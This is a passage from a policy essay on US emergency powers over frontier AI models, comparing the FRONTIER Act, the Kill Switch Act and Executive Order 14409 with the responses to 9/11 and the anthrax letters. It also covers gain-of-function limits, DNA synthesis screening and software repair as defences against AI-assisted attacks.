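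Commerce could issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act just as quickly, before any technical assessment, but the order would lapse after at most 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June restrictions lasted. To keep restrictions in place after that, Commerce would have to give written reasons and issue a 90-day order, which it could renew only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, according to the sponsors' *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

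Anthropic's draft would be stricter still. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at Commerce's request. The threshold would be an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold because it lost two products to an order from one cabinet secretary. But requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable safeguard if the court can act within hours, as judges do with urgent search warrants.

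The descriptions of these bills don't mention a cap on developers' liability like the one Congress gave the airlines. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed evaluators from most lawsuits, and two other bills would make it easier to sue AI developers over hacking by their agents. The main benefit for developers is that the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Overall, the third part of the prediction, that the state protects the industry, again looks weaker.

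### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The executive order was already in force when Commerce acted against Anthropic. Trump signed it on 2 June. On 21 May, he had rejected a stronger draft hours before he was due to sign it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly changed his mind because David Sacks, his former AI czar, had raised concerns.

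The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the head of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
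4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Other parts of the order fit the aviation pattern well. They direct agencies to strengthen their own systems, help rural hospitals and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. They also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order states that its provisions on releasing models do not authorise a compulsory licence.

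The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that companies could still release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

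Other critics think the review isn't voluntary. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's wait for approval of GPT-5.6 as a sign that Anthropic had not been singled out. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the detailed framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

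No published rule requires a company to get a licence before it sells an AI model, and a developer could in theory refuse the voluntary review. But the Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't cooperate. A developer that refused could lose its foreign customers, which leaves it little choice. Critics' description of the review as a licence therefore seems fair for the largest American developers, although nobody outside the process can say how often officials have delayed or changed a release.

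An unpublished framework is also a poor basis for emergency law. The duties and deadlines in the 2001 aviation act were public, so Congress could see when the new agency was falling behind. If Congress wrote the AI framework into law after an attack, most members would vote on it without ever having seen its earlier results.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 a series of computer failures halted air travel in the United States and disrupted Microsoft's email and some banking services at JPMorgan Chase. The failures followed months of news about AI agents breaking into computers, so people might easily have suspected an attack. On 17 November the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems and said the failures were not tied to cyberattacks.

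That explanation supports buying newer computers rather than restricting AI. The damage to travellers and bank customers would have been the same if the official had given a different cause, but the response might not have been. Blaming an AI agent would have given Lieu a much stronger case for passing his bill at once, while blaming criminals using a chatbot might have turned attention to identity checks.

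An official denial doesn't fully separate such events from the debate. The next day Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned the administration that AI-enabled threats were outpacing the country's defences. Their examples included rogue AI disrupting banking services, though it isn't clear whether they meant any of that month's failures. They asked mainly for stronger protection, including better defensive tools and security standards for AI agents.

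Officials had an answer within days in November, but they might take longer after a real attack because a model's role can be hard to establish. The test under the FRONTIER Act would be whether a model could "materially contribute" to the harm, and the government could order a provisional shutdown before it had determined this. Rules adopted after a wrongly attributed computer failure could remain after the error was corrected, as the Gore commission's security proposals did after investigators ruled out a bomb on TWA Flight 800.

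### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, and Lieu will become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. He wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January will expire, though its sponsors can reintroduce the same text.

Trump can veto what the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes. All three House bills in the table have a sponsor from each party, which gives them a better chance than the Sanders proposal.

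Trump's administration seems to object less to intervening than to fixed rules about when it must or may do so. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming compulsory licences. He might accept a bill that gave a cabinet secretary wide discretion and veto one that required a judge's approval or banned a class of models.

The parties also disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on safety disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In November Trahan published a revised summary that would let states keep stronger protections, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor,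 might not support that version.

An attack could settle such disputes quickly. Power was also divided in autumn 2001, with Democrats controlling the Senate, yet the parties compromised within weeks over who should employ airport screeners. But a compromise on AI might not come from any of the bills in the table. At the December hearing, Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft fell short before considering new ones. After an attack with a human culprit, tougher prosecution of people who misuse AI might be the easiest measure for both parties to support. That would fit the first part of the prediction better than a shutdown power would.

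Trump also wouldn't have to wait for Congress. The Commerce Department could send another export-control letter on the day of the attack, and the largest developers have already shown that they will obey or cooperate. A later law might mainly confirm, limit or extend what the administration had already done.

### The case for writing emergency law early

The Progressive argues that, before a crisis, the government should be given legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system, so that a shutdown doesn't have to wait for weeks of debate. Speed matters most if the model is still helping attackers or if others could copy the method, and less if the attack is over and investigators have found that the model made little difference.

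A prepared law can also assign responsibility in advance. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, considered a case of users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They recommend written plans, agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies. That division is a problem for the current bills, since one would put Homeland Security in charge, another Commerce, and a third the NSA.

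Thierer objects that officials are unlikely to stop a cyber emergency with a kill switch and "far more likely" to use it wrongly. He also fears that developers would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. That fear is less convincing for a shutdown power, because a company that can turn its model off has no reason to abandon its other precautions. His objection about misuse is more serious, because many businesses may depend on a model, and an official afraid of blame after an attack would have more reason to switch it off than to leave it running.

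Cato also worries about overreach, but its argument partly supports legislation. It points out that no statute written for AI now specifies what the executive must prove before acting against a developer, or requires it to publish its reasons. A president could use that freedom to punish a company for its politics. Cato overstates the problem when it says companies cannot challenge such action in court. One of Anthropic's customers sued in June, though no judge ruled on the case.

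The June order showed that the government already claims an emergency power, which a good statute could narrow. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could avoid the new limits by giving that reason again.

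The Patriot Act is a warning that emergency powers can last, since most of its temporary powers became permanent. The Kill Switch Act has no sunset clause, and the FRONTIER Act summary doesn't mention one, although individual FRONTIER orders would expire. An earlier Senate bill on testing advanced AI would have ended its programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Adding a similar clause to a shutdown power would be easier now than in the weeks after an attack.

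Lawmakers could also learn from the drills that Wasil and colleagues propose. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but officials may not know which hospitals, banks and utilities rely on a particular model. A rehearsal would let those organisations test their backup systems.

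## Where airports and AI models differ

The emergency bills before Congress rely on companies being able to switch their models off. A developer can switch off a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on computers the developer controls, but not an open-weight model, because anyone may have a copy.

The main argument for treating AI like aviation is the scale of the possible harm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, classes frontier AI as "security-critical", along with aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens, because the worst event in each could kill thousands of people within months. He proposes that AI developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and models his scheme on the rules in the other three sectors. Equally dangerous technologies can still need different controls,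 however, and airliners and AI models differ in six ways that affect whether an AI-assisted attack would lead to a response like the one in 2001.

### Checkpoints, copies and foreign suppliers

Every airline passenger has to walk through a checkpoint. Each request to a hosted model similarly passes through the developer's servers, where software can inspect it with far less effort than an officer needs to search a bag. But software can't always recognize a harmful request the way an officer recognizes a knife, because a harmless request can have the same wording. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this weakness is inherent in models and unlikely to be fixed. That gives developers a lasting reason to check who is asking, as OpenAI already does for cybersecurity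 work. For hosted models, this supports the first part of the prediction, that lasting rules will target users more than the technology.

In 2001 the FAA was able to clear US airspace in two and a half hours because airliners are large, easy to track and unable to stay up for long. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a law against using it would do little to stop people willing to break it. A government that wants to control such a model has to act before its release, which means limiting what developers may publish.

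The United States also controlled who flew in its airspace, and it made foreign airlines meet the new standards before they returned. It has much less power over foreign AI developers. Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the best open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories. Chinese models have usually trailed the leading American ones by six months to a year, though some recent ones are competitive on certain tasks. If Congress banned American companies from releasing model weights, attackers could still download Chinese ones. That makes a lasting American limit less attractive, which supports the first part of the prediction. Congress might instead ban the Chinese models, but Rescorla expects criminals to get them easily.

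### Better models, uncertain causes and a contested industry

An airliner built today is about as dangerous in a hijacker's hands as one built in 2001, so a cockpit door that was strong enough then is still strong enough. But AI models improve every year, so a list of dangerous requests written for this year's models may omit dangerous things that next year's models can do. An ability that only vetted customers have now may also appear later in a model that anyone can download for free. Rules could therefore last, as the fourth part predicts, long after they stop being useful.

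Rapid improvement also makes a limit on AI easier to accept, because a cap on the next model would withhold something the public has never used. Developers and investors would object, but most users would keep the models they had. A cap on airliners in 2001, by contrast, would have taken away flights people already relied on. This difference is one of the best reasons to doubt the first part of the prediction.

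The cause of an AI-assisted attack would also be less obvious. Millions of people saw the second aircraft hit the World Trade Center on live television. Rescorla says that to work out how much an AI model had contributed to a biological or nuclear threat, investigators would have to ask whether the attackers had lacked knowledge and whether the model could have supplied it. He cites an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources. An attacker would find the nuclear material much harder to get than the design, so a chatbot would make little difference. Rescorla thinks AI help might matter more for chemical and biological weapons, which require practical laboratory skill.

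This uncertainty would give opponents of any AI law a reason to wait, whether the law targeted users or models. It might also lead people to blame developers unevenly. A developer that hosts its model may have a record of the attacker's conversations and be blamed for not acting on it, as OpenAI was over Tumbler Ridge. A downloaded model need not leave any record outside the attacker's computer. Congress might therefore concentrate on hosted models and their users even if more attackers were getting help from open-weight models.

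The last difference is that many voters oppose AI, which was not true of air travel in 2001. This weakens the third part of the prediction, as the votes against data centres suggested, and the fifth, because AI use is less certain to keep growing. The difference could shrink if hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend more on AI models, because a shutdown would then be more like the grounding of flights, and developers could more easily ask for help.

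### Two biological attacks

Suppose a small group plans to start an epidemic and uses an AI model to prepare. It could use a hosted American model or run an open-weight model on its own computer. Either way, the group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The developer can ask for identification and close accounts. DNA suppliers can check customers, and laboratories can vet staff. | DNA suppliers and laboratories can still act, but the developer can't. |
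| Inspection | The developer's software can refuse requests. DNA suppliers can check what customers order. | DNA suppliers can check orders. |
| Hardening | Vaccines, early detection and prepared hospitals can reduce the number of deaths. | The same |
| Capability limit | The developer or the government can withhold a dangerous ability from everyone, or withdraw the model later. | The developer or its government can act only before release. |

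With the hosted model, there are more chances to stop the group, some of them before it tries to buy anything. They may all fail, as federal investigators showed when they got four chatbots to help with mock attacks. After an attack, politicians would ask who held the account and why the developer's software had answered. The obvious remedies would be identity checks for sensitive biological questions and a duty to report suspicious customers. Both are rules about users, so the first part of the prediction would probably be correct.

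If an attacker used an open-weight model, the developer would have no account to close, and Congress couldn't compel a Chinese developer to do anything. Rescorla concludes that defences against such models have to be mostly physical, such as restricting materials and detecting suspicious attempts to obtain them. After an attack, Congress could ban American developers from releasing powerful models' weights, which would count against the first part of the prediction. It could also pass a pending bill requiring all DNA suppliers to check their customers. That would resemble the airport response, except that the checks would apply to DNA buyers rather than AI users. The prediction could then be wrong about AI rules even though Congress had again chosen to screen people.

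### The anthrax letters

A week after the September 2001 attacks, someone began posting letters with anthrax spores to news organisations and later to two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters are a closer precedent than the hijackings for a biological attack planned with AI, because the sender needed scientific skill and a dangerous material.

Congress responded mainly with rules about people. The Patriot Act made it a crime for certain groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, to possess select agents, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A June 2002 law required laboratories that held select agents to register with the government, and required the FBI to vet the staff who handled them. A 1996 law had already led to registration for laboratories that shipped or received the agents. The select-agent rules still apply in 2026, according to Mondaq's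 *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

Meanwhile the government paid for much more work on the same pathogens. The biodefence research budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1 billion in 2003. The government also built new high-containment laboratories and stockpiled vaccines, and the Postal Service installed anthrax detectors in its sorting centres. In 2005 Congress shielded makers of emergency vaccines and drugs from most lawsuits.

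All five parts of the prediction fit the response to the anthrax letters reasonably well, including the growth in use, since more scientists worked with dangerous pathogens after the letters than before. But this response isn't an independent test, because the same Congress was writing airport rules in the same weeks, and fear from one attack affected how it dealt with the other.

The case also shows how vetting can fail. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access, and the government's response gave many more people similar access. An AI developer that opens its most dangerous functions to thousands of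 vetted users takes the same kind of risk.

### Limits on pathogen experiments

The United States has also restricted dangerous research itself. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Scientists call this work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Earlier that year federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers on the NIH campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects one at a time.

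President Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, went further by suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." It cited COVID-19 as a warning about work without adequate safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, Trump signed the order the day before a Biden-era oversight policy was due to take effect.

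The permanent replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. A new independent body must first review any project that has only the potential for such an outcome. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition on such work. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the policy could leave the country less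 prepared for outbreaks.

This history is evidence against the first part of the prediction, since it shows that a government can limit a dangerous technology and even impose a stricter limit years after lifting the first. But those limits followed fears about laboratories, mainly of accidents. The anthrax letters raised fears of a malicious person, as an AI-assisted attack would, and Congress responded by concentrating on who could handle pathogens.

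The government also had an easy way to limit pathogen research, because it funded much of that work. The 2026 policy states that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so the government can't limit it by withdrawing grants.

The policy is also more lenient towards computing than laboratory work. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern takes part. Making the agent in a laboratory would still fall under the rules. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The administration was willing to ban funding for laboratory experiments but generally chose not to limit the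 AI work that might lead to them.

### Checks on DNA orders

Many biologists order custom-made DNA from companies. A careful supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This screening combines access control with inspection for the supplier, but for AI policy it works like hardening because it makes an attack more difficult whichever model the attacker uses.

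Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace American nucleic acid screening back to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. They describe the practices since then as a series of reactions, much as the 9/11 Commission's staff described aviation security. Companies began checking orders voluntarily, and Gammack, a DNA-company executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the arrangement is still "largely an honor system", in which a supplier that skips the checks can take business from one that does them.

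The government first used research money to put pressure on suppliers. The ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes rules of April 2024 that told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening standards. Trump's 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace them. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

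Federally funded researchers will have to use certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, run all but the shortest orders through approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run jobs that the software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. The policy won't be fully in force until October 2027.

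The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said the policy doesn't cover desktop machines already in use, and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the policy but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Screening software will also have to recognise sequences designed by AI, which may not resemble anything in existing databases.

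Bills in both houses would cover more of the market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced one in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to check orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies may sincerely fear an attack, but they also have an interest in rules that burden somebody else. DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support is more persuasive because they would have to do the screening. However, a compulsory rule would also stop competitors from undercutting them.

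If an AI-assisted biological attack happened soon, the DNA bills would be among the easiest to pass because they are already written, have support from both parties and don't require investigators to determine what the AI model contributed. This fits the second part of the prediction well.

DNA orders resemble air travel more than downloaded models do, because a supplier has to ship something physical to the customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would want to keep selling to the American market. That influence depends on suppliers complying. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences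 in realistic tests.

### Repairing software before attackers exploit it

For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is to find and repair flaws in software, and AI has made finding them much faster. Rescorla reports that Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But most organisations will be searching at the same time as attackers with similar tools, who may exploit a flaw before its owner can distribute a repair. Rescorla therefore expects attackers to have the advantage for some time.

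A more thorough remedy is to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of error. This used to cost too much, but AI can now do a lot of the work. Programmers used Anthropic's Fable to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the safer language Rust in less than two weeks. But such rewrites may not make software more secure overall, because people can't easily review so much new code. Rescorla would start with hospitals, transport, power and water, and with widely used free software that has no large company behind it. He thinks government money and coordination could help a great deal.

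Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that automated tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became important mainly for defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. They concede that early internet worms gave attackers a large temporary advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Restricting a new model for a few months can help in such a period, provided defenders use the time to make repairs.

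### Resilience or limits on models

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation mainly because they think AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Governments can control nuclear weapons, at great cost, because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The methods are widely known, and a well-funded rival can match a leading model within months. A government that relied on restricting models would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight releases, then on remote access to hosted models and perhaps on the movement of researchers. One leaked model or a cheaper training method could still defeat the effort.

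They also object that such limits burden companies that haven't directly caused the harm, and that presidents often impose them without Congress. They are more willing to accept testing before release, because it can give defenders time to prepare.

They argue less convincingly that terrorism with biological weapons is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online. But a model can answer follow-up questions and help someone understand a mistake, which a web page can't. Rescorla cites evidence that models can outperform experts on questions about biological laboratory technique. This evidence doesn't prove that models could guide a beginner through a whole project, but it is a reason to treat them as more than a search engine.

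Supporters of limits argue that resilience can't do enough in time. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan are answering, argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Others believe only a halt would work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. They mainly fear an AI system that nobody can control, which checking users would not prevent.

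The best argument for limits to prevent misuse is that a model can't be recalled once its weights are released, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. If a future open-weight model could help many unskilled people start an epidemic, screening that caught most of their DNA orders wouldn't be enough, and the only reliable time to act would have been before the release.

The claim that only limits can work still goes too far. Limits can't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, whereas resilience measures such as DNA screening and software repair can still protect against their misuse. An American limit also wouldn't bind Chinese developers unless China agreed to a similar one.

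For future models, the choice depends on how quickly governments can build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at the patient, coordinated work this requires, and the DNA policy is an example. It arrived 15 months late, covers only part of the market and depends on an agency that may not get the money it needs. If open-weight models trail the leading models by a year or less, several generations could appear before such defences are complete. It would then be worth delaying the release of a model with a specific, demonstrated danger, even if only by months.

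Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that making powerful models widely available could make a future superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A serious biological attack before October 2027 would come while the DNA policy was only partly in force. Congress might then extend the checks to every buyer, but it might also restrict the models as well if it decided it couldn't wait for the checks to take effect.
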